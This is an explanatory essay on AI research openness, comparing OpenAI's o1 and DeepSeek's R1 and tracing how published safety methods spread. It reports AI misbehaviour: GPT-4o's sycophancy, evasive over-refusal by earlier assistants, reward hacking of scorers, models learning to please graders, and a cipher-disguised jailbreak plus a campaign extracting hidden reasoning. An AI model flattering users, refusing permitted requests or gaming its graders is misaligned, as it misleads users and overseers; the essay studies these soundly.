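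Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that AI research could speed up the development of dangerous models whether companies publish it or keep it secret. If she is right, returning to the old norms of openness would carry risks as well as benefits for safety, because outsiders could check a method but everyone could also use it to build more powerful systems. The French deputies had no reason to consider this with photography, and none of the speeches for the 1839 bill mentioned a danger in letting everyone have the process.

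The heads of the leading companies now say they favour openness. In September 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company wanted to be "extremely transparent", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the public deserved to know what was going on. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, proposes that the companies start by publishing the compute used to train each model, a figure they already have. In the 2025 Index, only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, had disclosed it. Competitors would get an idea of how much a developer had spent, but they would not learn how to train the model.

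## A withheld training method recovered: OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The company published the model's results but kept the training method secret. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many of the same tests, and described how it had trained the model. Anyone could then read a method that produced similar results, although OpenAI had neither sold nor published its own.

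### What OpenAI announced

Most of OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, is about results. On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each and 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts. It also beat experts with PhDs on a set of hard science questions.

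The account of the training was much shorter. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, the working that the model writes before its answer. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Accuracy kept improving with more of this training and with more time spent on each question. OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the practice questions or how it scored the answers.

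OpenAI also hid the chain of thought from users and showed them a summary that the model wrote. Customers still had to pay for the hidden text, which Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, found frustrating. OpenAI said it had weighed "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring". Monitoring meant reading the chain of thought for signs of, say, an attempt to manipulate the user. OpenAI thought this would work only if it did not train the model to make its chain of thought acceptable to users, and it did not want to show them the unedited text.

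So OpenAI had both a safety reason and a commercial reason for hiding o1's reasoning. The safety reason doesn't explain why OpenAI withheld the training method, and the announcement gave no separate reason for that.

Even so, OpenAI revealed more than Daguerre did when he showed someone a finished plate. Competitors knew that reinforcement learning on long reasoning worked and that more of it worked better. They could also study several examples of the model's reasoning that OpenAI published with the announcement.

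### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. The researchers made the first, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek's existing base model, without first giving it worked solutions to imitate. Training repeated the following steps 10,400 times.

1. The model writes 16 answers, with working, to each of 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming.
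2. A program scores every answer by fixed rules. It compares a mathematical result with the known solution, or runs a piece of code against a set of tests. The model also earns a reward for putting its working and its answer in the right places.
3. The program compares each answer's score with the average for the 16 answers to that question.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely. A limit on the size of each change, and a penalty for moving too far from a recent copy of the model, keep the training stable.

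The comparison in step 3 produces a number called the advantage:

*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*

Here *r* is the answer's score, *m* is the group's mean score, and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's scores are. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, then *m* is 0.25 and *s* is about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.58.

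If 15 of the 16 answers are right, each of them gets 0.26 and the wrong one gets −3.87. Rare successes and rare mistakes therefore count the most. If all 16 answers get the same score, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A developer using this method needs many questions that its model gets right only some of the time.

DeepSeek calls the algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It simplifies an older algorithm, PPO, which usually requires a second model of about the same size to predict the scores. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves memory and computation. In a trial on a smaller model, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so the choice of algorithm probably affected the computing resources needed more than the final result.

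As training went on, R1-Zero's answers became longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, and the model revisited its working more often. OpenAI had reported that o1 learned to recognise and correct its mistakes. DeepSeek got similar behaviour by rewarding correct answers, without access to o1's hidden reasoning.

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an answer. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It then trained the model on about 800,000 examples. Three-quarters of these were reasoning problems, for which DeepSeek had kept only correct solutions. In a last round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek added two models that scored answers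 for helpfulness and harmlessness. It used these scores only for the final 400 steps, because with longer training a model can learn to raise its scores without giving better answers.

### Results and cost

The table compares R1 with o1 and with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary assistant that DeepSeek had built on the same base model. The o1 scores are for a December 2024 version. DeepSeek took them from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China.

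| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics (%) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| Aider-Polyglot, editing code (%) | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions (%) | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

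Reinforcement learning increased R1-Zero's AIME score fivefold, from 15.6% at the start of training. R1 matched o1 in competition mathematics and came close in programming contests. It was far behind on factual questions, which depend more on what a model learned in pre-training than on how well it reasons. DeepSeek had found a way to produce o1's most distinctive ability but had not reproduced the whole model.

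DeepSeek put the cost of the training at $294,000, based on 147,000 hours of chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. This widely quoted figure leaves out salaries, preparatory experiments on a smaller model, and the base model, which cost about another $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computation as o1, counting the base models, but calls its figure for o1 speculative.

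### What DeepSeek withheld

DeepSeek released R1's weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. By September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of the paper, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The revision added the training cost and more technical detail, so even this relatively open company published its method in two parts, eight months apart.

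DeepSeek still did not release the complete training data or the training code. Guo and colleagues give the number of questions (26,000 in mathematics, for example, and 22,000 in the sciences) and describe the kinds of sources they came from. For the base model, they say only that the text came from ordinary web pages and e-books. A team trying to repeat the work would have to collect its own questions and work out which were hard enough to be useful.

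Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* reports that Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, was satisfied that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand" and that others could now check and improve its algorithms. A researcher in AI governance is less satisfied and, in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, calls for mandatory, structured documentation of training data. Kambhampati is judging the disclosure of the algorithm, which another developer can program from a one-page description, while the researcher is judging the disclosure of the data, which nobody can reconstruct from a list of categories.

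### How the method could have reached DeepSeek

A competitor can obtain a withheld training method, or the ability it produces, in at least five ways. It can infer the method from the product, piece it together from published research, hire people who know it, or steal it. It can also use distillation, training its own model on the product's outputs, which can transfer an ability without revealing the method.

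The first of these probably helped DeepSeek. Epoch AI compares a breakthrough to the first four-minute mile, because once one company has succeeded, others know it can be done and put more effort into it. News of Daguerre's pictures had spurred Bayard on in much the same way. Several other developers released reasoning models within months of o1. The model was also not a complete surprise. By mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more computation when answering, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026).

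The evidence that DeepSeek drew on published research is stronger, because it is in DeepSeek's own paper. OpenAI researchers published PPO, the algorithm that GRPO simplifies, in 2017. DeepSeek's researchers published GRPO itself in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. OpenAI had also published work on rewarding individual steps of reasoning, which Cloutier and colleagues see as an early hint of o1. But DeepSeek decided against using a learned model to score reasoning, whether step by step or at the end, because the model in training could exploit the scorer's mistakes.

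Nothing suggests that DeepSeek learned the method by hiring from OpenAI. Its paper credits members of its own team with the main ideas, including Junxiao Song for proposing GRPO and for introducing rule-based rewards in mathematics. Epoch AI notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. DeepSeek could still have learned something from informal conversations, such as those at conferences, which a list of credits would not include.

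In January 2025, soon after R1 came out, OpenAI said it suspected that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek first answered in the *Nature* version that September, according to gmt8press' *DeepSeek responds for the first time to the questioning of OpenAI* (2025). It said it had trained the base model only on text from the web and e-books and had not deliberately included anything from OpenAI's models. But it acknowledged that some web pages contained many answers written by those models, and that the base model might have learned from them indirectly. Scientific American reports that DeepSeek also denied, in documents released with the paper, that R1's success had depended on copying rivals' outputs.

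Outsiders cannot check the training data, so they have to take DeepSeek's word for some of this, though the dates support its account on one point. DeepSeek says the base model's knowledge ends in July 2024, two months before o1's release, so the OpenAI text in that model must have come mostly or entirely from older models that did not reason like o1. R1-Zero then improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME through trial and error. DeepSeek could have used o1's visible answers in the later stages of training R1, but OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, which was the most useful part.

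Distillation works well when the reasoning is visible. DeepSeek trained a smaller Alibaba model on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, and that model scored 72.6% on AIME without any reinforcement learning of its own. OpenAI therefore had a good commercial reason to hide o1's reasoning, even though hiding it did not stop DeepSeek from developing R1.

Theft is the explanation with the least support. OpenAI complained about the use of its models' outputs, and no public evidence indicates that anyone took the o1 method from its computers or files. DeepSeek most likely knew from o1 that the approach could work and developed its own version from published research, much of it DeepSeek's own. OpenAI has never published its method, so nobody outside the company can say how closely the two match.

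More recently, OpenAI alleged in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) that outsiders had been manipulating its models into reproducing their hidden reasoning since early July, without breaking into a database. It linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that it offered no hard evidence for this link. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) covered reports that both companies had trained newer models on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Even if true, these claims are not evidence about how DeepSeek made R1 two years earlier.

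### How far open-weight models trail

R1 is one case, and may have been unusually fast. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) cover many more. They usually take an open model's score and count back to when a closed model first reached it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026, when the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a combined index of difficult tests, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then scored 60, and this method doesn't show how long open models will need to reach that score.

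Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four months for the first five months of 2026. The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists autumn 2026 estimates of six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven months for a visual reasoning test based on furniture assembly.

Government testers have found similar gaps. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier in the spring of 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that open models trailed by four to seven months on offensive cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has broadly held since then. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November, did about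 as well on three new tests as a closed Anthropic model from June.

Some of the variation comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Training on tasks like those in a public test can inflate a model's score, so the private figure is probably the better guide to the gap in overall ability, though it is based on only eight benchmarks.

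The trend is disputed too. Cloutier and colleagues think the time open models take to catch up roughly halves with each new era of AI. They count 8.5 months for the first reasoning models, and 4.8 and 6 months for the two closed models they use to mark the start of the era of agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer. Three eras are few to base that conclusion on. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, and Epoch AI's average has risen slightly since 2025. Most of the 2026 estimates fit a lag of four to eight months, depending on the task, but they don't clearly show that it is shrinking.

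### Lag in models and lag in methods

These figures measure how long open developers take to match a finished model, which can differ a lot from how long they take to learn a method. In the o1 case, DeepSeek published a working method after four months, but by Cloutier and colleagues' count, an open model did not fully close the gap until an improved R1 came out in May 2025, after 8.5 months.

Computing power explains part of the difference. A smaller company could know every method its rivals used and still be months behind, because it would have to train the model, which Epoch AI suggests might take three months, and would need more time and chips for experiments. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI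 companies*.

Distillation, by contrast, can shorten the lag in models, because a company can train on a rival's outputs and match some of its scores without finding out how the rival achieved them. Epoch AI thinks this might let a developer reach a given level of performance with several times less computation, though it considers the evidence patchy. If distillation became much harder, the lag could grow even if methods were no more secret than before.

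The gap between release dates also understates how long the original developer had the method to itself. GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. OpenAI must also have had o1's method for some time before September 2024, so its lead over DeepSeek was longer than the four months between the two releases.

The lag in finished models is an even worse guide for safety methods. A better way to train reasoning raises scores that every competitor watches, so they soon know there is a new method to find. Improvements in monitoring a model, or in testing it for dangerous abilities, may not raise any of those scores. An open model could catch up on every measure of ability while its developer remained years behind on safety.

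R1 may be an early example. OpenAI also reported in the o1 announcement that it had taught the model the company's safety rules and how to reason about them. An early version of o1 responded safely to 93% of a set of difficult harmful requests, compared with 71% for the older GPT-4o. DeepSeek rated R1's safety without an added filter as moderate, about equal to GPT-4o's. The companies used different tests, so the comparison is rough, but DeepSeek had matched o1 at mathematics while claiming only GPT-4o's level of safety.

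## Safety methods that competitors published, and who took them up

DeepSeek had to find its own way to train a model like o1. But OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had published several of the main methods of making a model behave well, so rivals could learn them from papers. Using even a published method takes money and effort, so the history of these methods is a fair test of whether publication leads to adoption.

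### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not define precisely enough to program. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this ability. People compare pairs of attempts at a task. A separate reward model learns to predict which attempt they will prefer, and the main model trains to get high scores from it.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used human judgments to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. Earlier researchers had used human ratings on much simpler tasks. The team came from two rival laboratories, OpenAI and DeepMind. Their contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better one, usually within five seconds. With about an hour of such choices, the team taught a simulated robot to do a backflip,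 although nobody had written a rule for scoring one.

The reward model gives each attempt a score. If attempt A scores *a* and attempt B scores *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is:

*P* = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

Here exp(*a*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *a*. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, *P* is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Only the gap between the scores matters, as with chess ratings, and a gap of 3 raises *P* to 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns higher probabilities to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is −ln *P*, where *P* is here the probability the model assigned to the option the person chose. In the first example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so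 that one careless click would not distort the scores too much.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, which often failed to do what users asked.

1. About 40 contractors write examples of good answers, and GPT-3 trains on a set of roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers.
2. The contractors rank between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. Nine ranked answers give 36 pairs to learn from. A smaller model trains on the rankings for 33,000 prompts and becomes the reward model.
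3. The main model answers another 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

In step 3, the model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. To discourage this, the program subtracts a penalty from the reward, β × ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the probability the model now gives an answer and *q* is the probability the model from step 1 gave it. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the logarithm is 2.3, so with β at 0.1, a reward of 2 falls to 1.77.

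The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had only 1.3 billion weights and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Training the largest version took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. The paper included the formulas, the amounts of data and the instructions for contractors. OpenAI kept the customers' prompts and the contractors' rankings, so another company had to collect its own.

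### Constitutional AI

Anthropic had used feedback from contractors to train a helpful and harmless assistant, but the contractors rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. The assistant learned to refuse controversial questions and could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of a conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human judgments of harm with a short list of written principles and a model that applied them.

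1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply.
2. An instruction, drawn at random from 16 principles, tells the model to criticise its answer and then rewrite it. The process runs four times for each prompt.
3. A fresh model trains on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
4. This new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model estimates which of them better fits a principle.
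5. A reward model trains on these estimates and on human judgments of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF.

In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's first answer recommends an app. The model then criticises that answer because getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Its rewritten answer advises against the idea.

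The estimates in step 4 are probabilities. If the judging model is 70% confident in one answer, the training data record 0.7 for that answer rather than 1. Using probabilities gave much better results. Anthropic produced 182,831 comparisons of harmfulness this way without human labels, but it still used 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

Testers found the new model less harmful at a given level of helpfulness, and it was almost never evasive. But the comparison favoured the new method, because the testers had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the older models had learned from judgments made without that instruction. Too much training also produced a new fault, in which the model lectured people or added stock reassurance that they were valued.

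Bai and colleagues put the principles, example prompts and test questions in a public repository. They did not release the models, and they admitted that they had chosen the principles ad hoc for research. Anthropic published the constitution for its product, Claude, on 9 May 2023. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) cites that constitution when discussing who should write such rules.

### Deliberative alignment

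Neither of these methods shows the model the text of the rules, so the model has to infer them from examples of answers that comply. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment*, published on 20 December 2024, describes how the company taught its reasoning models the text of its safety policies.

OpenAI began with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It gave the model harmful or borderline requests together with the relevant policy, and the model wrote out its reasoning and an answer. A reward model with access to the policy filtered the results. OpenAI then removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model on the filtered examples, so that it learned to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model to score its answers.

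In OpenAI's main example, a user asks for an untraceable way to take payments for a pornographic site, disguising the request with a simple letter-substitution cipher. The model decodes the request, identifies it as an attempt to get round the policy, and refuses. Across OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted more of these attempts than GPT-4o did and refused fewer harmless requests.

Another developer could follow this procedure, but two important things were missing: policies to teach and a reasoning model to start from. The paper named OpenAI's policies as the material to teach, and *STAR-1* (2025) criticizes earlier work for not supplying concrete policies or datasets. In December 2024 OpenAI was still keeping secret how it made its reasoning models. DeepSeek released R1, with its reasoning visible, a month later.

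STAR-1 then built its own version, using R1, an open-weight Chinese model, to supply what OpenAI had withheld. The paper divided harmful requests into eight categories and wrote a policy for each, borrowing from the published usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. It gave R1 the requests with the matching policies and kept about 1,000 of the best results as training data. On average, reasoning models trained on them scored 40% higher in four safety tests and 1.1% lower in five reasoning tests.

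### Who used them

The table lists early examples of use by others, but earlier ones may exist. A company can use a method for years before mentioning it, so the gaps between the dates are upper limits on how long adoption took.

| Method | First public description | Early documented use by others |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | June 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind | Anthropic, 2022; Baichuan (China), September 2023 |
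| Constitutional AI | December 2022, Anthropic | Dromedary, a research model, 2023; DeepSeek (China), December 2024 |
| Deliberative alignment | December 2024, OpenAI | STAR-1, a research dataset, April 2025 |

Anthropic's use of human feedback is weak evidence that publishing a method leads competitors to adopt it, because some of the researchers behind the method moved there from OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote both the 2017 paper at OpenAI and the Constitutional AI paper at Anthropic, and Amanda Askell worked on InstructGPT before joining Anthropic. They brought their experience with them, including whatever tacit knowledge the papers left out. Jan Leike, who was at DeepMind in 2017, also changed companies and took a lead role on InstructGPT at OpenAI.

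The Chinese examples are better evidence, because neither company had hired the inventors. *Baichuan 2* (2023), a report on a Chinese developer's open models, cites Anthropic's finding that making a model more harmless can make it less helpful. It reports that Baichuan's safety training made the models much more harmless without making them less helpful. That result comes from the developer's own tests, but the report shows that a distant competitor had read the American research and was working on the same problem.

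The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) names Anthropic's Constitutional AI as a method DeepSeek used. Where a program could not check an answer, DeepSeek had the model vote on its own answers and used the votes as feedback. The report says this greatly improved the model's performance in "subjective evaluations", meaning tests that depend on a judge's opinion. It reports no reduction in harm from the method and lists no principles, so a reader cannot tell whether the rules DeepSeek applied had much to do with safety.

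Wide adoption of Constitutional AI would not by itself make models equally safe, because companies can use the method with very different rules. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on a family of its models, lists six kinds of content that the models should not produce, including hate speech, instructions for causing real-world harm, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. Another developer might think the medical rule too strict, or add political topics that its government wants the model to avoid.

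So far, there is clearer evidence that researchers have taken up deliberative alignment than that OpenAI's competitors have. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls it the first method for aligning reasoning models with selected examples of reasoning, and describes SafeChain and STAR-1 as following a similar strategy. The survey also reports a finding that simple reasoning can make a model about as safe as elaborate reasoning, so rivals might get much of the benefit from a cheaper version. Models trained with deliberative alignment can still behave unsafely, which *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces to the base model.

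### Improvements by outsiders

Photographers who had never met Daguerre soon shortened his exposure times, and outsiders have similarly improved the published safety methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is awkward to run because a developer must train a separate reward model and then keep the reinforcement learning stable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and Mitchell, May 2023), from a Stanford team, showed mathematically that the language model can serve as its own reward model, which removes the need for both the separate model and the reinforcement learning.

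Their method, DPO, starts from the same preference formula but replaces the reward model's score for an answer with β × ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the answer's probability now and *q* is its probability before training. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the answer that people preferred and halved that of the other. The two logarithms are 0.69 and −0.69, a gap of 1.39. With β at 0.1, the gap in scores is 0.139, and the formula gives a probability of 0.53 that people prefer the first answer. Training raises this probability directly, without generating new answers, which makes the method much cheaper. The saving matters most to small teams.

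Others then revised DPO. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes two successors. One of them, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, does not need pairs of answers. A person only has to mark each answer as desirable or undesirable.

Researchers did similar work on Constitutional AI. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) describes Dromedary, which also had 16 written principles but was trained without reinforcement learning. *C3AI* (2025) addresses the weakness that Bai and colleagues had admitted by offering a way to choose and test principles, some of them from Anthropic's list. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) extends the idea to rules for robots and compares many machine-written constitutions, including some that start from Anthropic's.

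None of these teams needed permission or a licence. Publication therefore had much the same effect on these methods, at least among researchers, as it had on photography according to premise 3.

### Safer, or more useful?

Developers had commercial reasons to adopt all of these methods, most clearly in the case of InstructGPT. Testers preferred a small model trained with human feedback to one a hundred times larger, so the method offered companies a better product at much lower running costs. During training, OpenAI prioritized helpfulness over avoiding harm. The model usually followed harmful instructions, and when told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

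Ouyang and colleagues used the term "alignment tax" for the performance that a model loses when a developer makes it behave better, and they warned that a technique with a high tax "might not see adoption". Their first attempts made the model worse at some standard language tasks, but mixing ordinary text back into the training recovered most of the loss. They presented this low tax as good news for safety, and they were probably right, because a competitor could adopt the method while giving up little that its customers wanted.

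Constitutional AI reduced the evasive answers that annoy users, and it saved paying people to judge harmful text. Deliberative alignment reduced needless refusals as well as dangerous answers. Both papers report gains in safety, but because the methods had these other benefits too, their spread cannot show that a company would adopt a method for safety alone.

A better test would be a published safety method that offers little commercial benefit or makes a product less attractive. Checking a model for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, nearly fits that description. People may well prefer flattering answers, and if they do, a reward model trained on their preferences will reward flattery. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier Anthropic papers on the problem, so OpenAI could read about it.

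In the spring of 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that agreed with users so readily that many complained. OpenAI later admitted, in a statement quoted in the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), that it "didn't have specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy". It had done research on related subjects, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but had not yet made that research part of its release process. OpenAI trusted favourable results from tests in which some users received the new version over the doubts of its expert testers.

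So a rival had not adopted the published research, and OpenAI had not applied its own research to its product. The AI Disclosures Project attributes this to competition for market share. It also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought the episode was an honest technical mistake at a company that cares more about useful answers than about keeping people engaged. The episode fits either explanation. Even if Lambert is right, OpenAI routinely measured whether users liked an update but not whether it flattered them.

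Companies can also adopt safety methods that competitors haven't published. They widely use safety filters, but Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their collection. A rival can see that a competitor's chatbot has a filter and build one without reading a paper about it.

Comparisons between companies are of limited help here because most measure what companies disclose. For example, Meta scored zero for safety measures in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, but it may have adopted some without disclosing them, or it may have adopted none. Meta does publish usage rules, which the STAR-1 team borrowed.

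### Research that companies still publish

AI companies have become more secretive about how they train their models, but they still publish a good deal of safety research. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, written at five large companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They used an OpenAI model to help classify the papers and counted 1,178, about one in eight, as research on safety and reliability. Companies contributed to 383 of those. Safety research made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

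Other researchers cite the companies' safety papers heavily. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations in this field than any of the six universities. These figures understate OpenAI's influence because they omit the InstructGPT paper, which alone had about 13,000 citations. But the total number of published papers seems to have fallen between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and the data end too early to show what happened next.

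Staff of competing companies still publish research together. On 3 December 2026, four researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* with one co-author each from OpenAI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research. They introduce a mathematical framework for measuring why some traits become more common in a model during reinforcement learning. A developer could use it to find which part of training encourages a model to chase rewards instead of doing the intended task.

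According to a note on the paper, the wider research programme belongs to the Apollo authors and does not necessarily reflect the views of the others or their employers. The collaboration is therefore more like the 2017 one, between individual researchers at different laboratories, than an agreement by companies to share what they know. It also concerns a general explanation of training, which reveals much less than a recipe would.

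Publication also lets outsiders check the companies' findings. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI described a way to test whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to please whatever grades it. The researchers train copies of a model on invented documents in which its grader and its users have different preferences, then see whose preferences the model follows. Later versions of OpenAI's o3 followed the grader's preferences more. For a course project, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developer has released versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The resulting paper, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find the effect.

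A single attempt on a different model does not refute the original result, because the effect may depend on the model or on how much training it has had. Outsiders can copy the test, but to settle the question they would need the intermediate versions of o3, which OpenAI has not released.

Missing data caused a similar problem with another OpenAI result from 2026. OpenAI reported that using reinforcement learning on realistic situations to train a model in traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction improved its behaviour more widely. The company did not publish the situations or the training data. For *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) made their own situations and used DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm to train an open-weight OpenAI model on them. They reproduced the main results on that model but got much weaker results on two other models.

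Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data were not good enough to improve the other models, or that these newer models had less room to improve. Early daguerreotypists had a similar problem when they followed the manual correctly but used impure silver. Samyani and Jozdien released their code, data and trained models, so the next team can rule out some explanations.

### Topics that companies neglect

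Most of the safety research that companies publish is about training models to behave well and testing them before release. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks that appear once people are using a product. The table shows how many papers they found, out of 3,578 from universities and 1,527 from companies. A paper with authors from several institutions counts as a fraction of a paper for each, so these totals are lower than the number of papers collected.

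| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical uses | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and addiction | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Universities published 2.3 papers for every company paper overall, but about six on medical uses and more than six on misinformation. The numbers were nearly equal on accuracy, which therefore made up about twice as large a share of companies' output as of universities'. This difference fits the commercial explanation for which safety methods spread, because customers notice when a model invents facts or writes faulty code, and a company that does nothing loses business. Strauss and colleagues found no papers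 on addiction to chatbots or on relationships people form with them, although families had already sued the companion service Character.AI over harm to teenagers.

The study's best-known figure is that these subjects account for 4% of the companies' papers, compared with 6% of the universities'. The 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, most of which have nothing to do with safety, so it does not support the AI Disclosures Project's conclusion that 96% of corporate "safety" output stops before a product reaches the public. By the study's figures, about 244 company papers were on safety, and 67 covered the neglected subjects. If all 67 were safety papers, they would make up 27% of the companies' safety research. The true share is lower, since many of the papers on medicine and finance were not about safety.

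A keyword search will also miss papers that describe the same risk in other words. The study left out system cards, in which companies report tests of a particular model and discuss persuasion among other risks. Both choices make the neglect look worse than it was. Even so, the choice of keywords alone does not easily explain why the search found so few company papers on medicine and misinformation, because it found many more from universities.

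University researchers cannot easily fill the gap, because the companies hold the records of how people use their products and how the models respond. Even if a company published every safety method it has, outsiders without these records could still be unable to study these harms. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give approved researchers limited samples of the records, auditors more, and regulators full access on demand. They also propose legal protection for companies that take part, since the records might otherwise help someone sue them.

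## Safety work kept inside companies or shared with a few

Outsiders cannot tell from published papers how much safety research companies finish and keep to themselves, and they have no list of it. The first evidence therefore came from people who had worked inside the companies.

### The hoarding hypothesis

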